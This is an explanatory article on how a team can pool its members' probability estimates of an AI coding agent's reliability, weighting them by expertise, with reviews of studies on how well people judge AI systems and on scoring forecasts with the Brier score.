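# Combining people's judgements of AI reliability, weighted by domain expertise

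## What a collective reliability assessment is

A collective reliability assessment is a group's estimate of how often an AI system does a certain kind of work acceptably, made by combining the separate estimates of several people who use the system. It can also be a yes-or-no verdict on whether the system is reliable enough for a stated use. Groups need one when they have to make a joint decision about a system and each member has seen only part of it. For example, a hospital department may have to decide whether a tool can sort its scans, or a software team may have to decide whether it can stop double-checking the code written by a coding agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step programming tasks by itself.

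People already pool such views informally. In interviews with 17 developers, *It would work for me too* (2022) found that online communities help developers decide how far to trust code-generating tools by sharing other users' experiences and evaluations. Participants in a longitudinal study, *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), described trust in these tools as a matter for the team as well as the individual, because the tools affected how much effort code review took and whose reputation was at risk. A formal assessment uses numbers instead of impressions and sets a rule for combining them, so the group can later check whether it was right.

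Suppose a team of five engineers uses a coding agent to write database migrations, which are scripts that change a database's structure, for instance by adding a column or splitting a table. A bad migration can destroy data, and it is often harder to undo than a mistake in ordinary code. The team must decide whether it can merge the agent's migrations into the shared code without a second reviewer. The database engineer puts the agent's reliability at 60%, while the other four each put it at 90%.

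### The terms

*Reliability* means the probability that a given version of an AI system does a given kind of task acceptably. The version matters because an update can change the probability, and the kind of task matters because the probability can differ between tasks. According to *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work* (2026), which draws on a large dataset of agents' contributions, reviewers merge pull requests (proposed code changes) from agents less often than those from people, particularly for complex work such as new features and bug fixes. Merge rate is only a rough measure of reliability, since reviewers also reject sound work. But because the gap depends on the task, there is good reason to ask the five engineers about migrations specifically rather than about code in general.

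Assessors may disagree about what "acceptably" means in the definition. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, argue that a system has as many "actual trustworthinesses" as it has assessors, because each assessor brings their own standards. Suppose the database engineer counts a migration as a failure if it locks a large table for ten minutes, and the others count only lost data. Then 60% and 90% may both be correct, but they are answers to different questions, and no formula can combine them into a sensible answer to either. So the team has to agree on a standard before combining the estimates.

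A *judge* is a person who gives a *reliability judgement*: either an estimate of the probability or a yes-or-no verdict that it is high enough for a stated use. (An AI model that grades outputs is a *model judge*.) The question put to judges should state the use, because the use affects how much reliability is needed. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares a patch that a developer reads before accepting with the identical patch committed by an agent without review. The developer can catch a mistake, but nobody notices a subtly wrong unreviewed patch until it fails in production, so the severity of a failure dominates and the same patch calls for different evidence. The paper's framework is conceptual and has not yet been empirically validated, but the same reasoning applies to reliability judgements. If an agent has a 90% probability of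 producing a correct patch, that probability stays the same when the team stops reviewing its patches, but 90% may no longer be enough.

*Domain expertise* is knowledge of and skill in the kind of work the AI system is doing. *Judging competence* is the probability that a person's yes-or-no verdict about the system is correct. The database engineer clearly has the most domain expertise on the team, but the usual measures of expertise do not measure judging competence. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) scored its participants' expertise from years of experience, frequency of work with and without AI, and self-rated confidence, none of which measures how often a person is right about an AI system. It separately scored their willingness to delegate to AI, and sorted 20 people into seven trusting experts, seven trusting novices, five sceptical novices and one sceptical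 expert. The database engineer would probably also be a sceptical expert, and one participant is too few to learn anything about that group. How far expertise improves judgement is an empirical question with its own literature.

A *weight* is the number that sets how much one judge's view counts in the collective assessment. *Ground truth* is the outcome people later accept as showing whether the system's work was acceptable. For a migration, this might be a month in production with no lost data and no emergency reversal. Ground truth can come late, and people can dispute it.

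*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a judge is well calibrated, about 90% of the migrations they give a 90% chance of success will succeed. Checking calibration therefore takes many judgements, and one figure for the agent as a whole is not enough. In research on automation, "trust calibration" means something different. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) explains it as the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's trustworthiness. This kind of trust need not be expressed as a probability. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (2026) warns that a metric that captures calibrated trust within an expert team may not do so among newcomers.

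*Log-odds* rescale a probability *p* as ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They are zero at 50%, about 0.41 at 60%, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%. Log-odds change faster near 0% and 100% than near 50%. Going from 50% to 59% and going from 90% to 99% both add nine percentage points, but the second change cuts the failure rate from 10% to 1% and is more than six times as large in log-odds.

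### Belief, feeling and reliance

A collective reliability assessment is a belief about performance. People usually call this subject "trust", but that word also covers at least two other things. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) separates an assessment of a system's capacities, a willingness to rely on it, and the behaviour of relying on it. Some of the work it reviews also splits willingness into a part based on evidence and an emotional part. The useful division here is between a belief ("it gets nine migrations in ten right"), a feeling ("I'm comfortable with it") and an act (merging the migration unread).

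The three do not always match. An engineer may believe the 90% and still insist on reading every line, because the database holds customers' payment records. Another may think the agent mediocre but merge its work anyway because time is short. Schlicker and colleagues list time pressure and social conformity among the factors that can make behaviour look like trust when it is not. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural preprint in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but revised their own judgements about equally after advice from either.

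A collective reliability assessment includes only people's beliefs about how reliable the agent is, not their unease or their acts of reliance. A belief that the agent succeeds in about 90% of migrations can be checked against the agent's actual success rate. Unease is not an estimate, so its error can't be measured. An act of reliance already reflects the stakes, so a team that pooled its members' acts would count the stakes twice, once in the pooling and again in its own decision.

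This rules out some convenient data. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) describes a well-known breakdown of trust in automation into five parts: perceived reliability, perceived technical competence, perceived understandability, faith and personal attachment. If all five were averaged, an engineer's fondness for the agent could raise its apparent success rate. The paper also describes a "reliance rate", the share of a user's decisions that agree with the system's answers. This measures behaviour, and a high rate may come from a good agent or from an inattentive user.

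Reliability is also narrower than trustworthiness as some software researchers understand it. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and Ray, 2026) likewise treats trustworthiness as a property of the system, not a human attitude, but includes transparency and accountability, epistemic humility, and societal and ethical alignment alongside technical quality. A team that cares about all of these would need to ask about each one separately.

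Organisational psychologists study *team trust*, which sounds even closer to a collective reliability assessment. *Shaping a multidisciplinary understanding of team trust in human-AI teams* (Ulfert, Georganta and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a shared perception of trust towards the team as a whole, including its human and AI members. It is a property of the group, distinct from one member's trust in another, and the paper notes that there is no settled way to estimate it. The researchers' literature search returned 186 articles, of which four met their criteria and two were experiments.

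*Would you trust an AI team member?* (Georganta and Ulfert, 2024) then reports two experiments, with 247 teams of two and 106 teams of three. In the teams of two, people trusted an AI teammate less than a human one, apparently because they perceived it as less trustworthy. The teams of three showed no such difference in team trust. Team trust can be studied without measuring an AI's reliability. In the first experiment, teams chose features for a fitness app by text chat, and the "AI" was another participant who had learned to write like one. This is a sensible way to study how trust forms, but it leaves no AI success rate to estimate. The five engineers could have excellent team trust and still have a badly wrong estimate of their agent's reliability.

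### Why neither one view nor a plain average will do

One problem with asking only the database engineer, the simplest policy, is that the engineer's estimate depends partly on luck. Suppose the agent's true reliability is 75% and each engineer has seen ten of its migrations. By chance alone, about 24% of engineers would see nine or ten successes, and about 22% would see six or fewer. Two careful people could arrive at 90% and 60% for the same agent without either making a mistake. Combining five people's judgements narrows this spread because it draws on more cases, provided they have not all seen the same ones.

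The engineers also see different kinds of cases. If colleagues bring the difficult migrations to the database engineer, 60% may be a fair figure for those and 90% for the rest.

The plain average of the five estimates is 84%, or roughly one bad migration in six. If the disagreement does come from difficult and easy migrations, 84% is correct only when difficult ones happen to make up a fifth of the agent's work. Were they half of it, the right figure would be 75%. The average counts heads, and the number of heads on each side has nothing to do with the mix of tasks. (Here the better remedy is to ask about the two kinds separately.)

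The average also doesn't account for skill. Schlicker and colleagues point to evidence that people's ability to tell whether a system is failing depends partly on whether they can do the task unaided. An engineer who has never repaired a corrupted table may pass a migration that a specialist would stop, and then record it as a success. This is a reason to give the database engineer's judgement more weight. However, Schlicker and colleagues also describe a first-error effect, in which errors at the start of someone's experience with a system affect their judgement more than later ones. A specialist who saw a spectacular failure in the first week may still be rating the agent lower because of it.

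The team's five estimates may also not be independent. Schlicker and colleagues distinguish primary cues, which come from the system itself, from secondary cues, which come from other people's assessments of it. Relying on secondary cues saves work but spreads any error the first assessor made. If three of the four people who estimated 90% took that figure from the fourth's report, the team has closer to two independent sources than five, and the average of those two is 75%. The *effective number of judges* is the number of independent judges who would provide as much information as the actual, partly dependent ones. The five figures alone don't show whether the four agree because each saw the agent do well or because they talked to one another.

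### The steps and where they come from

A procedure that takes these problems seriously has five steps.

1. Collect the judgements. Each engineer answers the same question, about the same version of the agent and the same kind of migration, and does so before hearing the others.
2. Combine them with an *opinion pool*, a formula that turns several people's probabilities into one. The plain average is the most familiar, and other formulas can give noticeably different answers from the same five numbers.
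3. Weight the judges, using their past accuracy, their credentials or the pattern of agreement among them.
4. Check for dependence, and discount agreement that comes from a shared source.
5. Act on the result: set the figure against what a bad migration would cost, decide about the second reviewer, and keep a record of what happens next.

In practice a team may go back and forth between the middle steps, since what it learns about dependence bears on the weights.

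The methods come from three older fields. In expert elicitation, specialists estimate probabilities where data are scarce, as in the study of earthquake hazard or nuclear waste. Voting theory describes when a majority is more likely to be right than its individual members. Research on crowdsourcing, where many workers label the same items, has produced ways to estimate each worker's accuracy when the correct labels are unknown. Most of the evidence for these methods therefore comes from people judging things other than AI systems.

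A few recent projects have applied expert elicitation to AI, though to a different question. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), in which experts estimate alone, discuss their disagreements, and may then revise their estimates without having to reach consensus. The workshop in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) followed a similar pattern. For each of five cybersecurity tasks, experts had seven and a half minutes to make a first estimate and, after discussion, two and a half to revise it. They estimated the risk that a malicious actor develops malware, starting from a baseline of 25% for an actor without a language model's help. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied the Delphi method, an iterative way of collecting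 and combining forecasts, to the claims in structured arguments that an AI system is safe, and tried language models in place of human experts.

At best, these closely resemble a collective reliability assessment. The outcomes their experts forecast are rare or hypothetical, or may never become known, so the experts can seldom learn whether they were right. The five engineers can find out more often, because many of their migrations will succeed or fail within weeks.

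### Whether anyone has tested the whole procedure

No computer-science preprint found so far reports a field trial of all five steps with people judging an AI system they use at work. Medical or industrial research may include one. The closest study found is *TIP* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023), a laboratory study of trust in drones.

Fifteen pairs of participants searched simulated sites for threats over 15 sessions, each person with help from one of two drones. One drone detected threats with 90% accuracy and the other with 60%. After each session, participants rated their trust in the drone they had just used from 0 to 1 and shared the rating with their partner. They then rated their trust in their partner's drone and in their partner.

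Guo and colleagues model a person's expected trust as α/(α + β), where α represents accumulated good experience and β accumulated bad experience. Direct experience adds to α when the drone succeeds and to β when it fails. If a partner reports a lower rating than the person's own, β grows by the difference between the ratings, multiplied by the person's trust in the partner and by a personal sensitivity. If the partner's rating is higher, α grows in the same way. Suppose one of the engineers has α = 9 and β = 1, which gives a rating of 90%, and hears 60% from a colleague whom they trust at 0.8. With the sensitivity set at 1, β rises by 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the engineer's rating falls to about 88%. Trust in the colleague acts as a weight, which each listener sets privately.

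The model matched participants' ratings more closely than a version that left out partners' reports. Its typical error was 0.057 instead of 0.085 for the better drone, and 0.082 instead of 0.107 for the worse one. Some of that gain was expected because the simpler version is the same model with two adjustable quantities fixed at zero, and Guo and colleagues compared the two versions on the same data they used to fit them. The result makes it plausible that people's views of a machine change with what their colleagues report, which would make their judgements less independent.

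The error measures how far the model's estimates are from people's ratings, not how far those ratings are from the drones' real reliability of 90% and 60%, so it does not show whether pooling makes a group more accurate. The participants also had information that the engineers lack, because a screen after every session showed them how many correct choices their drone had made. None of them had special expertise to weight, and Guo and colleagues did not test a combined score for either drone.

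## How well people judge AI reliability, and what expertise adds

Giving a database engineer's estimate more weight makes sense only if people who know databases can also tell how often an AI system is right about databases. The evidence on this is recent and mixed, and the studies are hard to compare because researchers use "expertise" to mean several different things.

An engineer may have fifteen years of domain expertise but only a month's experience with AI tools. Self-rated expertise is how skilled people believe they are. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) use "experts" for participants who rate their own financial expertise highly, and warn that the label does not imply professional standing. Weights should reflect how well people judge AI reliability, and domain expertise, experience with AI tools and self-rated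 expertise do not measure that.

Domain expertise could still improve judging competence, because a reviewer who knows the work should miss fewer failures. Suppose an agent's true reliability is *p*, and a reviewer wrongly rejects a share *r* of its sound migrations and misses a share *m* of its bad ones. The reviewer will then see a success rate of

*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*m*.

Suppose *p* is 75%. A generalist who accepts all sound work but misses 60% of the bad migrations would estimate 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6, or 90%. A specialist who catches every bad migration but also rejects one sound migration in five would estimate 0.75 × 0.8, or 60%. The engineers gave these same two figures. If they arrived at them this way, the expert is no closer to the truth than the others. A longer record wouldn't help, because everyone would keep miscounting in the same way.

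The formula covers only migrations that a reviewer has looked at. The team has to decide about future migrations, including some kinds that nobody has yet given the agent, so each judge also has to generalise from what they have seen.

### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, set out to measure how a person who has seen a model's answer to one question revises their belief that it will answer another correctly. They call this the *human generalisation function* and write it as *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*), the believed probability that model *f* gets question *x* right, given its answer to question *x*′.

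People use a model where they expect it to succeed, so a better model can do worse in practice if people generalise wrongly about what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that answer all arithmetic questions correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and it never fails. A user who decides that the second is "good at maths" gives it all three kinds of question, and it fails a third of the time if the three are equally common.

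In the survey, respondents recruited online first estimated how likely a large language model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, covering school and university subjects, law, business and reasoning puzzles. Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 before-and-after judgements. They did not name the models, so respondents could not judge them by brand.

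For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one did not change the respondent's belief about the other. The researchers therefore steered later rounds of the survey towards pairs likely to change beliefs. They also trained a small language model, BERT, to predict from the text which pairs would change beliefs. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, BERT ranked them correctly about 81% of the time. A simpler model, given only whether the first answer was right, did so 60% of the time. People's generalisations therefore have a common structure, so several judges may well make the same wrong inference from the same evidence.

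Failures moved beliefs more than successes did. BERT predicted that a wrong answer had a 46% chance of changing a person's belief about another question, compared with 32% for a right answer. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, found something similar among 157 people in a simulated course-planning session. When a human adviser made a mistake, participants trusted the adviser less, but they did not trust the AI more for visibly correcting it. The participants were lay people, and they rated their trust rather than estimating a success rate. Still, an engineer could easily remember the one time the agent lost a table better than the forty runs it completed without errors.

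Most of the wrong inferences that Vafa and colleagues give as examples would be sensible if made about a person. Respondents who saw a model solve a problem about consumer spending and saving became more confident that it could do a line of basic arithmetic. Llama-2 70B, one of the models tested, got the economics right and the arithmetic wrong. It also correctly answered a question about which footballer was playing where after a series of swaps, but failed on a puzzle with almost the same wording. It answered correctly when asked what Hume thought morality rests on, but failed to pick out the clearly immoral act when one story involved a stabbing and the other a parent taking away a child's games.

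To compare models, the researchers scored how well people's beliefs matched each model's performance. If a person gives the model a probability *b* of being right, a right answer earns *b* points and a wrong answer earns α(1 − *b*). Dividing by the largest possible total puts the score between 0 and 1. The weight α sets how much wrong answers matter, and each value corresponds to a person who uses the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α). This threshold is 50% when α = 1 and 99% when α = 99.

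At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score of eight models, 0.569, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the worst, 0.466. At the 99% threshold, Alpaca had the best score, 0.392, and GPT-4 the worst, 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, which is harmful when mistakes have serious consequences.

The evidence for that reversal is weak. The gap is 0.013, it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the beliefs behind it are BERT's predictions of what people would think. The level of the scores is more informative. With α at 99, nearly the whole score depends on questions the model got wrong, so a score near 0.38 implies that the predicted belief in a right answer to those questions was roughly 60%. For all eight models, then, BERT predicted that people would lean towards expecting a right answer on the questions the model got wrong.

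None of this shows whether experts generalise better than other people. Vafa and colleagues studied respondents in aggregate and say that individuals may differ. They also tested generalisation from a single answer, whereas an engineer may have seen dozens. They expect people to generalise differently as they get used to these systems.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and we found no repeat of the survey with models from 2025 or 2026. Later work suggests that newer models' abilities can still be uneven in ways people would not guess. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that even researchers may expect a model's success to carry over between tasks as a person's would. It cites a 2025 finding of "potemkin understanding", in which a model passes one test of a concept but fails another that any human who understood the concept would find easy. For example, a model may define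 metaphor correctly but fail to recognise one.

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) examined how well language models predict facts about cases in a dataset. It found that success varied widely between prediction tasks built from the same data, and that subject matter did not explain the variation. Success on data fields that the researchers could check often did not carry over to one that they could not. If coding agents behave the same way, "it's good at databases" is a poor basis for predicting how an agent will do on the next migration, even when a domain expert says it.

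### Skilled players with AI partners

A quiz tournament comes closer to the engineers' situation, because the players were good at the task and worked with the same AI systems repeatedly. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced quiz players, in nine teams, played 24 games with 16 AI agents. The agents answered between 30% and 80% of the questions correctly. They went by nicknames, so players could learn about them only by watching them play. Before each round or game, every team picked two agents as teammates.

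Teams made two kinds of decision in each game. On "tossup" questions, any player, human or AI, could interrupt the reader to answer, and a wrong interruption lost the team points. Teams could mute an agent for the rest of the game, so they had to predict how well it would do on questions nobody had heard yet. On "bonus" questions, the team first gave its own answer, then saw both agents' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation. The team then had to judge those particular answers before giving a final one.

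The teams did well on the bonus questions, where their final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for their own first answers and 59.4% for a randomly chosen agent's. Gor and colleagues counted a missed opportunity when a team was wrong, an agent was right, and the team did not switch. Teams missed 3.9% of 998 such opportunities. They switched from a correct answer to an agent's wrong one in 1.7% of 666 cases.

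Those low rates somewhat overstate how well the players did, because in 820 of the 998 chances the team was unsure of its own answer and had little to lose by switching. When it was confident and wrong, it missed the agent's correct answer 16.9% of the time. The rate rose to 64.5% when one agent repeated the team's mistake while the other had the right answer, evidently because players took an agent's agreement as confirmation. There were only 31 such cases, but they account for about half of all missed opportunities.

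Muting is closer to a reliability judgement, and eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their agents on. Those eight captured 79% of the gain available to a player with perfect foresight. But only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment. Another 73% came too late, and the 18% that came too early were early by almost ten questions out of twenty. The one team that scored less by muting was a strong team that muted its agents too readily.

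Players' choice of AI teammates is a rough test of whether they could rank AI systems by watching them. At the in-person tournament, the order in which teams picked agents correlated with the points those agents earned (0.76, where 1 would be a perfect match). Online, the correlation was 0.57, which could be chance with only eight agents. Gor and colleagues note that players at the in-person event talked more about the agents, so their rankings may not be independent.

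It is less clear whether the better players were also better judges of AI reliability. The paper reports a calibration gap of 8% for high-skill players and 22% for low-skill players, which suggests that expertise helps. But according to the caption of a chart of the teams' errors, skill at answering questions does not predict skill at using AI. In that chart, teams of middling skill had the best balance of errors, while one strong team relied on the agents too little and one weak team relied on them too much. The two statements may describe different measures, and nine teams are too few for either to settle the question.

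The players also had the advantage of finding out within minutes whether an answer was right, while an engineer may wait weeks to learn that a migration was bad. When the two agents disagreed, the players' rate of choosing the correct one rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds.

### Experts and non-experts in hiring, finance and law

In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) compared people with and without a professional background in a field. Their chatbot, also called CRiDiT, tracks estimates of how far the user trusts it and how trustworthy it is during a session. If the two estimates differ by more than a set threshold, the program records over-trust or under-trust. There were fifteen participants, five each in hiring, finance and law. Eight had at least two years' experience in the field, and seven were doctoral students from other fields.

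The experts appeared to do much better than the non-experts. When the published counts are added up, the experts' trust matched the machine's score on 35 of 84 recorded steps (42%), while the non-experts' trust matched it on 6 of 60 (10%). The non-experts also over-trusted more often, on 48% of steps compared with 31% for the experts.

Much of that contrast comes from the three non-experts in finance, who had no matching steps. Without the finance sessions, the figures are 41% and 18%. The standard of comparison is also weak, because a hidden observer raised or lowered the machine's score by judgement. A "match" therefore means agreement with the observer's view, not with a measured success rate.

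The starting values are also a problem. Every session began with a trustworthiness score of 0.925, which the researchers took from the underlying model's result on a general-knowledge test. Participants' initial trust, calculated from a questionnaire, averaged 0.658. The thresholds were between 0.06 and 0.08, so all fifteen participants counted as under-trusting before they had asked a question. But trust of about two-thirds is not obviously too low for an unfamiliar legal chatbot, and a general-knowledge score is not evidence that people should trust it more.

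A better test of expertise came when the observer slipped flaws into the chatbot's responses. If experts spot errors that others miss, their trust should have fallen more often. In 16 of 25 such events, the participant's trust score did not change, and Ding and colleagues report that this was true of experts and non-experts alike. Twenty-five events are too few to rule out a real advantage for experts. The researchers say their results describe the program and support no conclusions about its users.

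### Why experts' errors may lean one way

If experts erred evenly in both directions, combining their judgements would cancel much of the error. But there is some reason to expect experts to lean towards distrusting AI, and averaging would not remove a bias they share.

In one study reviewed by Wolczynski and colleagues, experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, and those who dismissed it reached more wrong diagnoses. Novices were more easily misled by bad advice. Professional forecasters have also given less weight to algorithmic advice than lay people have, and this made them less accurate. According to the review, the main influence on whether people take AI advice is how capable they feel. If so, a team that weights its members' judgements by self-rated expertise will give the most weight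 to those most inclined to dismiss the AI.

Experts can come to rely less on an AI system even when it hasn't failed them. In an experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, participants made a series of personal finance decisions with AI advice that was always sound, but never learned whether they or the AI had been right. People who rated their expertise highly accepted less of the advice as the session went on. The decline was smaller when the AI gave no advice on a random subset of decisions, and the researchers attributed it to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own opinion. They also cite a field study in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped engaging with their AI tools because doing so was too much work. Judges like these would have stopped collecting evidence, so their estimates would be based on the tool as it was when they gave up on it.

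These findings concern what people do with advice, not how reliable they believe the AI to be. They are evidence against experts' reliability judgements only if the same habit affects how experts score the AI's work, so that they mark a correct answer wrong because they would have done it differently (a high *r* in the formula above). This is plausible for a database engineer with firm views on how to write a migration, but the studies in the review do not measure it.

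### Developers' forecasts against measured results

Experienced programmers have also made the opposite mistake. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 developers. The developers had worked on the large software projects used in the trial for an average of five years. They were less practised with the AI tools. Although 93% had used systems such as ChatGPT, only 44% had used Cursor, the AI code editor supplied for the study.

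The developers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, averaging two hours each. The researchers randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI and compared the time taken. The developers estimated the AI's effect beforehand and again at the end. Outside specialists also forecast the effect after receiving a detailed description of the study.

| Source of the figure | Change in completion time when AI was allowed |
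|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% shorter |
| Developers, after the study | 20% shorter |
| Machine-learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Economics experts | 39% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

The developers and the outside experts all got the direction of AI's effect wrong. Knowing the work seemed to help a little, since the developers' first forecast was off by 43 percentage points and the outside experts' by 57 or 58. Experience during the study helped even less, as the developers were still off by 39 points after completing about fifteen tasks each, roughly half of them with AI.

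The trial measured speed, not reliability. AI-written code can be acceptable and still take longer to request, check and tidy up than code the developer writes unaided, so the result does not show that the developers misjudged how often the AI's work was good enough. Speed may also be harder to judge than reliability, because a developer has to estimate how long the task would have taken without AI, whereas a failure such as a migration that destroys data leaves evidence. The trial is therefore a reason to be wary of experienced people's confident impressions, but only indirect evidence about how well they judge reliability.

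The finding is also specific to when the trial was run. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. For those ten, AI now appeared to shorten tasks by 18%, with a 95% interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For the other 47, the estimate was 4% shorter, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer.

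METR regards these numbers as unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. Others ran several agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier. So an estimate of "about 20% faster" was badly wrong for the tools of early 2025 but may have been about right, or even too low, for those that came soon after. A person's record of judging one version of a tool is therefore weak evidence of how well they will judge the next.

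Knowing about past errors might make people more cautious. In a later METR survey (2026), respondents estimated how much AI had raised the value of their work, and METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects its staff had the earlier gap between perception and measurement in mind. Nobody has checked whether their estimates were more accurate.

### When expertise should count for more

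Expertise should help most when people can inspect the AI's work but an outsider would struggle to see its errors. For example, anyone on the team can see that a database migration has failed when it crashes, but perhaps only the database engineer would notice if it ran cleanly and removed a rule that prevents duplicate payments. Most of the five engineers would count that migration as a success.

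The quiz study offers some support. Gor and colleagues looked at how teams chose a new answer when they could not simply adopt one that both agents shared. Teams that relied on their own knowledge of the subject were right 91% of the time. Teams that relied on the agents' stated confidence were right 55% of the time, but that group had only about eleven decisions. The comparison was not controlled, because teams presumably used their knowledge on questions where they had some. A correct answer was also available in every case, and a reviewer of migrations cannot count on that.

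There is much less reason to favour experts when predicting how the agent will do on kinds of task it has not yet tried. Database engineers, who know which migrations are hard for people, might reason that an agent able to split a table can surely rename a column. Vafa and colleagues give examples in which this kind of inference fails, and nobody seems to have tested whether specialists make it less often than other people. Specialists may even make it more readily, because they have a clearer idea of what ought to be easy. Someone who has used the agent on many kinds of work may be a better guide, but that is also untested.

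This suggests weighting the five engineers' judgements of completed work separately from their forecasts about untried work. The database engineer can help decide whether particular migrations were acceptable, and the team can weight everyone's forecasts more evenly until it has a record of who forecasts well.

The first job also lets the team estimate how much its generalists miss. Suppose they approve 90% of the agent's migrations, and the database engineer rechecks 30 of those they approved. If the agent's true reliability is 75% and the generalists never reject sound work, about five of the 30 will be bad. Multiplying 90% by 25/30 then gives the correct figure of 75%. But if the engineer also rejects one sound migration in five, she will reject about ten of the 30, and the same calculation gives 60%. The team can tell whether the rejected migrations were really bad only by finding out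 what they did in production.

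## Collecting judgements that can be compared and kept current

The team needs to know which migrations each judgement was about before it can find out what they did in production. An engineer who remembers that the agent "got about nine in ten right" may not know which migrations those were, which version of the agent wrote them, or whether a colleague was counting the same ones. A usable record needs seven entries.

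| Entry | The database engineer's record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 4.2 | The team mixes evidence about different systems |
| Kind of task | Database migration | A judge who saw hard work looks harsh |
| Definition of acceptable | No lost data and no reversal within a month | Judges answer different questions |
| Probability or verdict | 60% | Nobody can combine or score the answer |
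| Cases seen | 10, listed by number, 6 acceptable | The team counts the same migration several times |
| Date | 3 March | Old evidence counts as much as new |
| Later outcome | Blank until the month is up | Nobody learns whether the judge was right |

The date of a judgement matters even when the version is known, because the model may change while the version name in the record stays the same. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers sometimes update the models they host without changing the address that customers' software connects to, and their release notes rarely disclose what has got worse. With dates, the team can at least compare judgements from before and after a suspected change.

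### Why "I trust it" is not a number

If one engineer writes "I trust it" and another writes "it works 80% of the time", somebody would have to choose a number for the first answer before averaging the two. Choosing 100% would make the average 90%, even though the first engineer never gave a number.

The first engineer might mean that the agent is right more than 70% of the time, or more than 95%. Or they might be describing what they do with the agent's work rather than what they believe about it. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, use "trust" in this second sense and say that researchers still have no standard way to measure whether trust is well calibrated. Their own measure, the reward a team loses by following the wrong opinions, can't be averaged with a success rate.

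A yes-or-no verdict is usable if the record includes the threshold. "Yes, it succeeds at least 90% of the time" can be counted alongside other verdicts that use the same threshold. An estimate of 80% can be counted with them too, as a "no". But a "yes" can't be turned back into an estimate, since it could mean 91% or 99%. It is therefore better to ask for the probability and derive any verdicts from it.

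### Scoring a stated probability

Once the outcomes are known, the team can score the probabilities. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for an acceptable migration and 0 for an unacceptable one. A judge who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the migration is acceptable and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it isn't. The team then averages each judge's scores over many migrations. Lower is better, and a judge who said 50% every time would get 0.25.

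The measure comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried that forecasters would "play the system" by announcing whatever scored well instead of what they believed. His original formula also adds the squared error for the opposite outcome, so it runs from 0 to 2. In his example of ten real rain forecasts, it rained three times. The forecasts scored 0.19, while a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42.

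Under the Brier score, an engineer who believes that the next migration has an 80% chance of success can expect her best score by stating 80%. The table shows her expected score for each probability she might state. For comparison, it also gives the *absolute loss*, the absolute difference between probability and outcome, which the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) list beside the Brier score.

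| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected absolute loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Under the Brier score she does best by saying 80%. Under the absolute loss she does best by claiming to be certain. The general reason is that if she believes *p* and states *q*, her expected Brier score is

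*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

She can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when she states what she believes. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*.

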